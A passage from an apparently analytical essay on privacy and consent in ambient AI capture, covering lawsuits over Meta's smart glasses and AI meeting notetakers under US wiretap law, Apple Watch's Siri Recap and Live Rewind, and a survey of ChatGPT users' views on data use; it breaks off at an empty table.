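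Meta responded, "We disagree with these allegations and will fight them" (Hong, 2026, *'Feeding the beast'*). The company said that it may review what people send to Meta AI in order to improve its products, that many other companies do the same, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. Meta therefore accepts that review takes place but disputes that it is wrongful or hidden.

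The case was still pending in autumn 2026, and the allegations were unproven. By October it had become a consolidated suit, and the bystander class was still only proposed, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. Other claims have followed. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) cites a Los Angeles Times report that more than 70 users are suing over intimate footage. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports another proposed class action, in which a wearer says his glasses recorded several conversations although he never said the wake word.

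### The wearer's consent

Wearers have agreed to terms that say review of their interactions with Meta's AI "can be automated or manual", and the voice notice mentions trained reviewers several times. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer interviewed in *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026), doubted that a close reading of the policy would find any promise not to use human reviewers. The plaintiffs' better argument is that the advertising encouraged buyers to expect that Meta wouldn't use them. MediaLaws adds that the passage on human review in one of Meta's policies covers only voice services and doesn't address images or video. Even a careful reader of that passage would not have learned from it that a stranger might see footage of her home.

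Accidental recordings weaken this consent, because agreeing to terms in advance does much less to cover pictures a wearer never meant to take than pictures she knows she is taking. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the Austrian privacy organisation NOYB, said users may not realise the camera is recording when they talk to the assistant, and took the content of the Sama videos as a strong sign of this.

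The people in front of the camera gave none of this consent. Meta did mention their privacy in its marketing; the original complaint quotes the line "Built for your privacy and others' too". But a false-advertising claim normally depends on a purchase, and a bystander hasn't bought anything, so she needs a law that protects her privacy directly.

### The recording light

To alert bystanders, Meta's glasses have a small light on the front of the frame that comes on when the camera is recording. According to Carleton University, the camera will not work if someone covers the light, and the assistant tells the wearer to uncover it. TechRadar's *'Not easily visible… particularly outdoors and in direct sunlight'* reported that some wearers had found a way around this, which Meta blocked with new firmware in September 2026. The title quotes the Hamburg data protection authority's judgement of the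 light. Reuter (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*, reports that because of the light's limited visibility, the authority considered the glasses lawful only in exceptional cases.

A brighter light would help people notice the camera, but they would still learn very little from it. A woman at the next table cannot tell whether the wearer is taking a photo that will stay on his phone or asking Meta AI to translate the menu, in which case her face may go to Meta's servers in the background of the picture. The camera light also doesn't alert her to a request that uses only the microphone. Someone who notices the light can only leave, turn away or ask the wearer to stop, and none of these can recall a picture that the glasses have already sent.

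### The bystander's position

Suppose a woman in a restaurant is telling a friend about a job interview when the man at the next table says, "Hey Meta, translate this menu." His glasses send a picture that includes her and a few seconds of sound that include her voice. In Nissenbaum's terms, she is a subject of the flow, he is the sender, and Meta and possibly an annotator are the recipients. She had chosen to tell only her friend. The transmission principle also changes, from fulfilling a stranger's request for a translation to improving Meta's products.

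Under Meta's notice, the man can listen to this recording, download the transcript and delete it. The notice gives her no rights over the recording. She has no account through which to do these things and probably does not know that the recording exists. If she wrote to Meta, it could not easily help her, because finding every picture of her would require searching its files for her face, which is the facial recognition that regulators worry about. Hall told Gioino that bystanders were his biggest concern, because privacy laws protect wearers and their ability to manage their own data.

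Not knowing whether they were recorded also makes it harder for bystanders to win in court. In the Google Assistant litigation, people who could show a purchase fared better, and bystanders have neither a receipt nor a log of recordings. If Meta's blurring works well, it will make their task harder by removing the evidence that a particular person was in the frame.

### Whether agreeing to be filmed covers training

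The August complaint argues that even bystanders who see the glasses and agree to be recorded "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data", because Meta has not told them that it may store the recordings, have people overseas inspect them, and use them for AI.

This is convincing as a claim about consent. Permission covers a flow of information to certain recipients for a certain purpose. A patient who lets a doctor photograph a rash for her medical file has not agreed to its publication in a textbook. Similarly, a woman who lets a friend film her at a party has agreed to let him have the video and perhaps show it to people they know, but not to let Meta's annotators view it or Meta train models on it, because she hasn't heard about either.

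One objection is that this asks too much, since nobody who poses for a photo learns every place where it will end up. If the man's phone copies the video to a cloud storage company, that company is also a recipient she never approved, yet few people would say he had exceeded her permission. The storage company keeps the video for him, and her agreement can reasonably include the ordinary means by which a friend keeps and views a recording. When Meta analyses a frame to answer the wearer's question, it is arguably in the same position. Once it keeps the frame to improve later products, it is pursuing its own purpose, which her agreement with her friend does not cover.

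Meta's remark that other companies do the same suggests another objection. If everyone knew that recordings from AI glasses are used to train AI, agreeing to be filmed by them might come to include agreeing to that use. The Swedish shop visits suggest that this knowledge is not yet common. Ten shops in one country are a small sample, but if people who sell the glasses do not know where the data goes, we can hardly assume that someone filmed across a dinner table does. Wide awareness would not settle the matter either, because it could itself result from what Apthorpe called context gaming.

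A more serious difficulty is that the argument shows that consent is missing but not that it is necessary. Tourists film passers-by all the time without asking, and most people accept this. To win on this ground, the plaintiffs also need a rule that forbids Meta to train on a person's image or voice without their consent, and that rule will be easier to defend for some bystanders than for others. A pedestrian whose blurred face appears in a picture used to train a model to recognise kerbs loses little, and a blind wearer may later cross the road more safely. But an annotator who watches the woman in the bedroom undress wrongs her at that moment, even if Meta then discards the clip and no model ever learns from it. Most of the reported evidence against Meta concerns this kind of harm, done by people who watched footage rather than by a model that reproduced it.

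A single class of all bystanders would include both of these women. The complaint is strongest where the setting was private, where the glasses recorded by accident, or where a person looked at the footage. For a crowd in a public square, the plaintiffs would have to rely on the interests that Nissenbaum's evaluation weighs, which favor them less clearly. Meta could avoid much of the conflict by discarding each frame once the assistant has answered, and by training on footage from paid volunteers who film in places where everyone has agreed to it. It would then have fewer examples of the untidy rooms and bad light in which people use the glasses. That would make the product worse, but it does not justify using a recording from someone's bedroom.

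Under European law, a company needs a legal basis before it processes any personal data, a rule the American argument lacks. The Hamburg authority's conclusion is therefore more damaging to Meta than a finding that bystanders had not consented. That conclusion may not last, however. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) reports that EU member states are backing amendments that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for AI training and remove an unconditional right to object. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have meanwhile called for a common EU position on smart glasses, partly because of gaps in protection for bystanders.

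## AI meeting notetakers and United States wiretap law

People whose speech has gone into training data have begun to sue under US wiretap laws, which forbid outsiders to listen in on a conversation without consent. A leading case is against Otter.ai, a California company whose software takes notes in online meetings. In August 2026, a federal judge let the main claims proceed, largely because the plaintiffs allege that Otter trains its models on what it records.

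### How a notetaker joins a meeting

Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, attended a Zoom meeting in February 2025 where someone else was using Otter Notetaker. He sued Otter that August. According to his complaint, *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), the notetaker joins a Zoom, Google Meet or Microsoft Teams call as a participant and sends the conversation to Otter, which transcribes it as people speak.

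If the meeting host has no Otter account, the notetaker asks the host for permission to join and record. It doesn't ask the other participants, and they can't turn it off. If the host has an account and has linked it to the meeting software, the notetaker may join without asking anyone. Otter can notify participants before a meeting, but only if the account holder turns that setting on. Brewer's lawyers contrast this with Read.ai, a rival whose notetaker any participant can stop.

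According to Otter's privacy policy, which the complaint quotes, the company trains its AI on "de-identified audio recordings" and on transcripts, which "may contain Personal Information". Otter asks for explicit permission only before someone reviews a recording by hand. The policy leaves it to account holders to get permission from any "co-workers, friends or other third parties" whose information they share, though those people may never have seen the policy. Brewer says he had no reason to suspect that Otter itself, rather than the person using it, would keep his words, and that nobody told him it would train on them.

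He also doubts that de-identification protects him, because Otter does not explain its method. His lawyers cite a study in which a membership inference attack was still quite successful against a model trained on de-identified clinical notes. That model was not a speech recogniser, so the study shows only that removing identifiers does not guarantee privacy. Colleagues may also recognise a project or an illness described in a meeting transcript, even without names.

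ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) describes the later complaint that combined Brewer's suit with others. These plaintiffs add that Otter takes screenshots and makes voiceprints, which let it recognise the same speaker across meetings. They also object to how long Otter keeps the data. Otter's policy allows storage for as long as its stated purposes require, and one of those purposes, training, has no natural end.

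### One party's consent or everyone's

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally using a device to intercept the contents of a communication. It generally permits interception if one party to the conversation consents, and the person who brings a notetaker to a meeting is a party. Many states have the same rule, but others, including California, require everyone's consent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* calls these two rules one-party and all-party consent.

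One party's consent does not make an interception lawful under the federal act if its purpose is to commit a separate crime or tort (a civil wrong). The Otter plaintiffs rely on this exception, and Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* describes how they base their argument on AI training. The recording itself cannot easily count as the separate wrong, because then one party's consent would never be enough. The plaintiffs need something wrongful that Otter intended to do with the recording, and training is the obvious candidate. But they would still have to show that training on someone's speech without permission is a tort or a crime, and Otter can reply that its purpose was to improve a product. This makes the federal claim harder to win than the Californian one.

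California's Invasion of Privacy Act has two sections that matter most here. Section 632 forbids recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. Section 631 has four clauses, which make it unlawful to:

1. tap a telephone or telegraph line;
2. read or try to learn the contents of a message in transit without the consent of all parties;
3. use information obtained in either of those ways;
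4. help someone else do any of this.

A company can violate the second clause by transcribing a call as it happens, even if it never saves the audio. According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and the federal act allows $10,000 per violation or $100 a day, whichever is greater.

### Tape recorder or eavesdropper

A person cannot eavesdrop on his own conversation, so section 631 does not apply to the parties to a call. Whether it applies to a notetaker company depends on whether the company is the customer's tool or a third party. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced this distinction to two older California cases. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own telephone call and later played the tape to others. He was not liable,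 because the other speaker had known he was listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone secretly listen in on a call with her former husband. The California Supreme Court let the husband's claim proceed because the listener was an "unannounced second auditor". Otter in effect compares itself to the tape recorder in *Rogers*, while the plaintiffs compare it to the listener in *Ribas*.

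Federal judges in California disagree about how to draw this line for software. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a company called FullStory had recorded what visitors typed and clicked on Noom's website so that Noom could replay it. The judge treated FullStory as an extension of Noom because nobody alleged that FullStory had used the data for itself. On this narrower reading, a vendor is a third party only if it actually uses the communications for its own purposes.

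*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) replaced the requirement of actual use with a capability test, under which a vendor is a third party if it could use the communications. The judge reasoned that the third clause of section 631 already covers use, so requiring plaintiffs to prove use to show that a vendor was a third party under the second clause would make the third redundant. The judge also noted that the court in *Ribas* had not asked what the secret listener meant to do with what she heard.

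In the ConverseNow case, Eliza Taylor called a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza, and an AI assistant made by ConverseNow took the order. ConverseNow advertised on its website that its "self-learning system" improved by processing millions of conversations a month. The judge adopted the capability test and allowed the claim. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) describes a case against Google in which another judge in the same district had done the same for AI voice products that February.

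Taken literally, the test would cover almost every online service, since any company that holds a readable recording is technically able to train on it. Most judges have required more than technical ability. When customers of the health company Kaiser sued Salesforce over its chat software, the judge first found too little to show that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except supplying them to Kaiser. The claim succeeded at this stage only after the plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce trained AI models on the chats. In a case about calls to Capital One, the judge pointed to Amazon's service terms, which let it use the calls to develop machine learning. In these cases, capability has mostly meant permission, which a vendor usually grants itself in a contract or privacy policy.

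A notetaker's legality can therefore depend on whether its vendor has the right to train on recordings. Under either test, a vendor is probably a tool if it only stores recordings for its customer and has no right to use them otherwise, and probably a third party if it trains on them. The tests differ for a vendor that reserves the right to train but never does. Otter says in its policy that it does train, so the choice between the tests may matter less for Otter than for more cautious competitors.

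The capability test can seem harsh on those competitors, because a sentence that a lawyer added to the terms as a precaution may cause a harmless service to be treated as an eavesdropper. But a notetaker intercepts speech during the meeting, while training may happen months later. Under the narrower reading, nobody on the call could know whether the interception was lawful until the vendor had decided what to do with the recording. The capability test suits participants better because they can read a company's terms but cannot inspect its training runs. A vendor that has no plans to train can easily avoid being treated as an eavesdropper under this test by giving up the right to train.

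A ruling under the federal act favours vendors. In *Lisota v. Heartland* (2026), a case about AI analysis of calls about dental appointments, the court applied an exception for interception in the ordinary course of business. Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, reports that the court considered refining the AI with call data "at minimum incidental" to providing the service. This reasonably describes the vendor's business, since customers expect transcription to improve, but it is less persuasive for callers, who rang a dentist and did not ask for transcription. The ruling interprets a federal exception, so it does not settle who counts as a third party in California.

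### The ruling on Otter

Otter asked the court to dismiss the combined case. It argued that it only follows the instructions of whoever brings the notetaker to the meeting, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. Judge Eumi K. Lee heard the arguments on 3 August 2026 and ruled ten days later. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that she found it plausible that recording, transcribing and retaining private conversations without consent had injured the plaintiffs. She allowed the federal and Californian wiretap claims to continue, along with the voiceprint claims under an Illinois biometric data law. According to O'Connell, she also found it plausible that Otter had the wrongful purpose that would defeat one party's consent under federal law.

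On the main question, the judge accepted that Otter could be a third party because it allegedly kept conversations and used them to develop its own models. A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so the decision only lets them proceed with the argument, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) describes. Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the decision by presenting it as a holding that Otter was an eavesdropper. Otter can still contest how its software works and what participants knew.

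The judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and some of the narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend. Invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. Plaintiffs who had only called their conversations "private" or "sensitive" needed to give facts about what was said. A participant therefore has to reveal something about a meeting in a court filing to show that it was confidential. The required detail may be slight, however. In the ConverseNow case, Taylor's claim under section 632 went forward although she had only ordered a pizza and given her name, address and card number.

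### SoundHound, Granola and Google's Gemini

Three other cases test the same laws on products that listen in different ways. The table draws mainly on *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) and includes Otter for comparison.

| Case | How the product obtains communications | Use alleged | State of the case in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation* | A bot joins the meeting | Training on recordings and transcripts | Main wiretap claims going ahead |
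| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | A voice agent answers calls to a Chipotle restaurant | Keeping callers' information to improve AI models | Filed in California state court |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | An app captures sound on the user's computer, with no bot in the meeting | Training on anonymised meeting data, by default on some plans | Filed in federal court in July |
| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini features, on by default, work inside Gmail, Chat and Meet | Access to private communications and analysis of them | Dismissed in July with permission to amend; plaintiffs have amended |

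The restaurant told the SoundHound plaintiff that the call "will be recorded". She argues that the notice didn't mention that an AI company would use the call for its own purposes. If she is right, a visible bot called Notetaker may not be enough to establish consent either. Someone who sees the bot and stays in the meeting has arguably agreed to a transcript for the participants, but not to its use in training Otter's models.

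Granola's users have even more control over what other people know. The company advertises that no bot joins the call, and notifying participants is optional. Customers on the affected plans can opt out of training, but the other people on the call have no account through which to do so. They depend on the customer to tell them Granola is in use and to opt out of training, much as a bystander depends on the wearer of smart glasses.

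The Google case failed at first for lack of standing, the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court show a concrete injury. As the lawyer Vivian Wen explains, the plaintiffs listed sensitive information that Gemini "could have" reached but did not identify anything it had accessed or used. They could also turn the features off. This standing requirement is compatible with the capability test because the two apply to different questions. A plaintiff must show that something happened to her own communications to get into federal court, and she can then rely on what the vendor was able to do with them to show that it was a third party. The Otter plaintiffs could meet the standing requirement because they said that Otter had recorded them. The SoundHound plaintiff may have avoided federal claims partly because state courts can be less strict about standing.

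### Where wiretap law departs from contextual integrity

A new listener can be a problem under both wiretap law and contextual integrity. Brewer spoke to the people in his meeting, and Otter also received his words without his agreement. The capability test also helps with a gap in Nissenbaum's theory, whose five parameters do not include how a recipient uses information. Audio may take the same path to the same server whether or not a vendor can train on it. California judges who apply the test treat a vendor with training rights as a separate listener, so the difference in use becomes a difference in recipient, which is one of the five parameters.

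This works only if the vendor has those rights during the call. Suppose a notetaker company promises never to train on meetings, records them for a year, and then changes its terms and trains on the stored transcripts. For Nissenbaum, this is a new practice that needs its own justification. Section 631 probably does not cover it, because the company was only a tool when it recorded the meetings, and the clause on use covers only information obtained by breaking one of the first two clauses. Participants would need another law, such as one against unfair business practices. ZwillGen suggests that such claims, and claims for invasion of privacy, may be harder for companies to defeat early because they depend on what a reasonable person would expect. That standard is much closer to contextual integrity. But in the Otter case, most of the plaintiffs' invasion-of-privacy claims failed at the first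 attempt, while the more technical wiretap claims survived.

Wiretap law also gives little weight to the purposes of a setting. For example, Clifford Chance reports that a New Jersey engineering firm dismissed Lindsay Waninger, a scientist, in a remote meeting in February 2025, and that a Fireflies.ai notetaker kept recording after she left. It then sent her the transcript, in which someone hoped that her replacement would be "a relatively strapping young man". She has sued for sex discrimination. The remaining speakers plainly did not expect her to read their words, so sending her the transcript broke a norm about who would receive them. The transcript may also have exposed unlawful treatment, which a full evaluation in Nissenbaum's sense would count in favour of the disclosure. A wiretap court, however, would mostly consider whether the speakers had consented to the recording.

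Even all-party consent laws require consent only from the people in the conversation. For example, an employee might tell a manager about her depression so that she can take time off. If that manager discusses it with another manager on a call, and both agree that the notetaker company may train on the call, they have satisfied the consent rule. The employee has the most to lose if a model repeats what they said, but wiretap law does not require her consent because she was not on the call.

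## Apple Watch conversation summaries: capture without training

Amazon, Meta and Otter kept what their products captured and used some of it to improve their software. Apple says it does neither with Siri Recap, an Apple Watch feature that listens to conversations during the day and gives the wearer short written summaries. The feature is therefore a good test of whether ambient capture is still objectionable when nobody trains a model on the captured conversations.

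Apple announced Siri Recap in September 2026 together with Live Rewind, which shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of nearby speech as text. Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage* describes the pair as Apple's alternative to gadgets that record entire conversations. Both features arrived on 3 November in the first developer beta of watchOS 27.3, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). In early December they were still in beta, and Apple had given no date for a wider release. They are off by default and need a Series 12 or Ultra 4 watch paired with a recent iPhone. Apple offers them only in English and only to adults. They are not available in China and will not initially be offered in the European Union.

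### From the wrist to the summary

Apple's support page and an 11-page privacy paper describe what happens when Siri Recap is on:

1. A small AI model on the watch checks whether anyone nearby is speaking. This model "doesn't transcribe or record anything", according to the privacy paper, which 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes.
2. If the model detects a conversation, the sound goes into a buffer in the watch's Secure Exclave, a part of the chip that the operating system and apps cannot read.
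3. The watch encrypts the audio and sends it to the Secure Exclave of the paired iPhone.
4. The iPhone transcribes the audio and condenses the transcript to less than half its length, dropping filler, repetition and signs of tone. Both devices delete the audio.
5. The iPhone sends the condensed text to Private Cloud Compute, the servers Apple uses for AI tasks that are too demanding for a phone. A model there writes the summary.
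6. The summary returns to the iPhone, which stores it in the Siri app for up to seven days, or longer if the wearer saves it.

Some context goes to the servers along with the text. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) mentions calendar data, the wearer's city and whether the speech came from a song. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026), by a specialist who extracts evidence from Apple devices, adds that the context can include place labels such as "grocery store" but not exact coordinates.

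Live Rewind keeps much less. When the wearer presses the dial on the side of the watch twice, it displays the last 15 seconds of speech word for word. The watch and iPhone do all the processing, and the text disappears about 30 seconds after the display dims. If the wearer saves the text or asks Siri about it, it goes to Private Cloud Compute. To show speech from before the dial was pressed, the watch must already be holding the sound, so Live Rewind also listens continuously. The watch chimes when the wearer presses the dial, after the people nearby have spoken.

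### What Apple says it cannot access

Apple says that nobody, including the wearer and Apple, can access the raw audio, and that it therefore has no recording to hand over if someone demands one. It says Private Cloud Compute uses the condensed text only to write the summary, and never stores it or makes it accessible to Apple. iCloud copies the summaries between a wearer's devices, and Apple says it does not hold the keys to them as long as the wearer uses two-factor authentication and a passcode.

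The promise about audio depends on the design of the chips. If the design works as Apple describes, the forensic specialist expects that someone who breaks into the phone will find summaries but no sound files. The promise about the cloud requires more trust because, as Privacy Guides points out, the servers have to decrypt the text to process it. But according to *apple intelligence*, a guide on the US military website soc.mil, independent experts can inspect the software that runs on the servers, and Apple devices connect only to servers whose software appears in a public log. If Apple installed a version that saved transcripts without listing it in the log, iPhones should not send data to those servers. If Apple did list it, experts could examine it, though they might still miss a flaw. Amazon's customers had no comparable way to discover that the company was keeping transcripts of recordings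 they had deleted.

Apple built its current AI platform partly with Google technology, which raises the question of whether Google is another recipient of users' data. *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (Welch, 2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying users' requests are "never accessible to anyone".

Apple also says that no data from Siri Recap or Live Rewind trains its AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Apple Watch Siri Recap Summarized Conversations the Wearer Wasn't Part Of* (2026), which summarises reporting by the technology site 404 Media. If users share device analytics, Apple may still collect aggregated trends about what its AI features process, according to an Apple privacy notice (2026). The notice says Apple does this with privacy-preserving techniques, a category that includes differential privacy, which limits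 how much any one person's data can affect a result. Ordinary Siri requests have weaker protection because Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* allows employees to access audio from users who opt in, whereas Siri Recap leaves no audio to review.

If all this is correct, a remark made at a dinner where the host wears the watch goes to the host's phone and, briefly, to Apple's servers, but not to a human reviewer, a training set or a stranger who later uses the model.

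### Protections for people nearby

Apple lists several measures that are meant to protect the people around the wearer:

- Summaries do not say who spoke, even with labels such as "Speaker A".
- Siri Recap tries to leave out hateful language, content that promotes self-harm, financial data, government identifiers, authentication data and some personal identifiers.
- It pauses while the wearer listens to something through paired headphones or uses noise cancellation on Apple's own headphones.
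- Live Rewind plays a chime, even when the watch is on silent, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol.

Apple acknowledges that a summary may include a name that somebody said aloud, that the filter may miss sensitive information, and that a recap may omit or misstate important details. It also asks wearers to consider the people around them when a conversation might be private. Six Colors reports that the filtering happens in Private Cloud Compute, so a card number that someone reads aloud could reach Apple's servers before the software removes it.

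Apple's examples of what the filter removes do not include health information, one of the things people are most likely to mention in confidence. Omitting speaker labels does little to protect people from the wearer, who usually knows who was talking, though it would help more if a stranger obtained the summary.

Siri Recap itself gives people nearby no signal that it is running. The watch notifies the wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops, but other people can't see the schedule. Meta's recording light is hard to see outdoors, but it at least faces the people in front of the camera.

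### The reviewers' tests

The most troubling results come from *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says* (Cox, 2026). Joseph Cox, a reporter for 404 Media, wore the watch over the Thanksgiving weekend with Siri Recap running all day. In a café the following Monday, the watch summarised his chat with a barista, who did not know it was listening. It then summarised the barista's conversations with other customers while Cox sat in a corner typing. The summary included what a group of friends had done while drunk and the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard these details and learned them only from the summary.

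At home, the watch produced a summary of a therapy session that Cox's partner was having. It also summarised some of a phone conversation that the partner had in a different room. Bot Mutiny reports that the partner thought the therapy summary was inaccurate. Cox also found that people sometimes could not hear Live Rewind's chime during a conversation.

In *I let Siri listen to my conversations for weeks* (2026), republished by IT Brief New Zealand, a CNN reporter who tried Siri Recap for several weeks found that its summary of a private conversation with the reporter's husband got an important health detail wrong. The reporter also captured private conversations by accident because the feature stays on until the wearer turns it off. When a friend told a story about an acquaintance who was helping to produce a musical, the recap described the reporter as the producer. Tangermann's *New Apple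 Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (2026) describes a similar error, in which the watch worn by Victoria Song of The Verge summarised TikTok videos as if they were part of her own life.

Other reviewers were less worried about privacy but doubted the feature was useful. MacRumors' *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) concluded after two weeks that the safeguards limited the feature's value, and AppleInsider's *Hands on* (2026) reached a similar view after a day. The CNN reporter found some recaps helpful, including one that preserved a detail for a future story, but a recap of family plans included the line "Reassurance given that there will be enough food".

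Each of these accounts is one reviewer's trial of beta software, and Cox deliberately used the most intrusive setting. They show that Siri Recap can summarise strangers' conversations and a therapy session, but not how often it does so for an ordinary wearer. Researchers could measure this by playing scripted conversations at set distances from the watch, much as Dubois and colleagues played television shows near smart speakers.

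### Why the watch summarises strangers

Apple says Siri Recap uses signals such as the length and clarity of speech to prioritise the wearer's conversations over those of passers-by. Bot Mutiny reports that when Cox asked about the café, Apple repeated statements from its website, including that the feature will summarise a lecturer in an otherwise quiet room. The lecture example helps to explain what went wrong in the café, because a student at a lecture and a reporter typing near a talkative barista both sit in silence while someone else speaks clearly and at length. Only the student is paying attention, and the length and clarity of the speech do not reveal that.

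Prioritizing a conversation also matters only when there are two to choose from, and Cox was not having one of his own. His result in the café therefore contradicts the impression Apple's claim gives more than it contradicts the claim's literal wording. The phone call in another room is harder to reconcile with the claim, since speech from another room should usually be less clear.

Apple could reduce the problem by having the watch recognise its wearer's voice and discard any conversation in which the wearer doesn't speak. Song attributes some of the errors to Apple's decision, made for privacy reasons, not to train the feature on the wearer's voice. That seems a poor trade-off, because a voice profile kept on the watch would expose only the wearer, who has agreed to use the feature, and would protect many people who have not. The feature would no longer work for lectures, but Apple could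 add a lecture mode that wearers switch on.

### Amazon's Bee

Bee, Amazon's AI wristband, also discards audio but keeps more text. Amazon says Bee processes conversations in real time without ever storing the audio. It keeps transcripts and summaries, which Amazon says only the customer can access unless they choose to share them. Amazon's announcement does not mention model training. If Amazon can't read the transcripts, it can't train on them, but this doesn't settle what it may do with transcripts that customers share.

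| | Siri Recap | Live Rewind | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capture starts | On a schedule or by hand | Continuous buffer; a double press shows the text | Press of a button |
| Audio | Deleted after transcription | Deleted after processing | Never stored, according to Amazon |
| Text available to the wearer | Short summary | Up to 15 seconds, word for word | Transcripts and summaries |
| How long the text lasts | Up to seven days, unless saved | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless saved | Customers can delete it at any time |
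| Signal to people nearby | None | Chime, animation and microphone symbol | Green light |

Bee's transcripts reveal more about the people nearby than Siri Recap's summaries do, and Amazon advertises insights drawn from months of conversations. But the CNN reporter, who usually asked for people's consent before using devices like Bee, found Siri Recap harder to describe because it produces neither a recording nor a transcript. Apple's decision to keep less could therefore lead users to ask fewer people for consent.

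### A breach without training

Apple compares a recap to notes someone might jot down after a conversation. The comparison is mostly fair for the wearer's own conversations. The barista told Cox how he had bought a video game cheaply, and few people would object if a customer remembered the tip or wrote it in a diary.

The comparison fails for the other customers, because Cox could not have made notes on something he had not heard. People in a café know a neighbour may overhear a few words, but they expect the neighbour to be busy and to forget most of it. Siri Recap changes the transmission principle by turning talk that would have been forgotten into text the wearer can keep indefinitely. It also makes Cox a recipient of a conversation he was not listening to. The subjects include the girlfriend's family, who may never have been in the café.

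The therapy session is a clearer breach. Patients speak to therapists in confidence, often about the person they live with, who may be the person they least want to hear it. Apple's encryption keeps Apple and outsiders from reading the session, but the partner wearing the watch still gets a summary. Capturing the session also undermines the purpose of therapy, because a patient who has to wonder whether a partner's watch is on will hold things back. An inaccurate summary could do more damage than an accurate one, because the partner may act on something the patient never said. All of this harm can happen without Apple reading the text or training a model on it.

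Privacy advocates objected on similar grounds before the beta appeared. *Watch what you say* (Whittaker, 2026) quotes Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as saying that technology companies increasingly frame privacy as a personal responsibility when it also depends on social contracts. Whittaker adds that Apple has not explained how other people can opt out.

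The writer John Gruber, quoted in Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), defends Apple. He thinks devices that capture conversation are inevitable, and would rather see Apple set an example with a limited version than follow companies that store whole days of audio. He also notes that a watch has to be unlocked on its owner's wrist to listen, so nobody can leave one hidden in a conference room to record. That protects against deliberate bugging, but it doesn't help a partner in the next room on a phone call that the wearer isn't part of. Any example Apple sets would also include capturing people without a visible signal. Whittaker worries that less careful companies will copy the listening without the engineering that protects the data.

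Apple's design may also leave the wearer with most of the legal risk. Californian judges who apply the capability test would probably treat Apple as the customer's tool, but the wearer has still captured the conversation. One-party consent cannot excuse this if the wearer was not a party to the conversation, as in the therapy session. However, the federal Wiretap Act covers only intentional interception. It is also unclear whether sound that a device deletes within moments counts as a recording under state laws against recording. Whittaker cites a Bloomberg report in which lawyers said the features conflict with the law in several states.

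### Where the wearer sends the text

Apple's protections cover the summary while it stays in the Siri app, but wearers can share it. The CNN reporter showed a meeting recap to a colleague who had missed the meeting, and she found it useful. Most offices would accept that. Showing a friend the recap of a partner's therapy session would be a second breach, and Apple's software can't prevent it.

Wearers can also export recaps and saved Live Rewind snippets to other apps, which have their own rules on storage and training. Cox mentions a New York Times report about a man who uploaded transcripts of his dates to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He captured them with his phone, but an Apple Watch owner could paste a recap into a chatbot just as easily. If the chatbot's developer trains on users' conversations, the other person's words could end up in a training set even if Apple kept all its promises.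 A short recap would contain fewer of those words than a Bee transcript, but it could still include a name and an illness.

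## Chatbot conversations: what users accept and what developers' policies allow

The largest American chatbot developers train on what their users type, including any recap pasted from a watch, unless the user objects. They have a better claim to consent than the makers of pendants or smart glasses, because a chatbot user has an account, has accepted terms, types on purpose and can usually change a setting. Two studies from 2025 help test that claim. One asked ChatGPT users which uses of their chats they would accept, and the other examined what developers' policies permit.

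### A survey of 300 ChatGPT users

Sarah Tran and colleagues surveyed 300 adult ChatGPT users in the United States for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received the participant's ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven details: the recipient, its country, its purpose, which conversations it received, whether anyone had informed or asked the participant, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details. Participants rated how appropriate and how concerning each scenario was on a 100-point scale. The average ratings were 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

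Random variation let the researchers estimate the effect of each detail separately, with a model of this form:

rating = baseline + effects of details that differ from the baseline + participant's general tendency + error

In the baseline scenario, an American hospital receives all of a participant's chats in order to improve people's experience with AI. The participant is asked for consent beforehand, and the chats are anonymous, with identifying details removed. The model's estimated ratings for this scenario are 41.4 for appropriateness and 62.4 for concern. The table shows how some changes to the scenario affected those ratings, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

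| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
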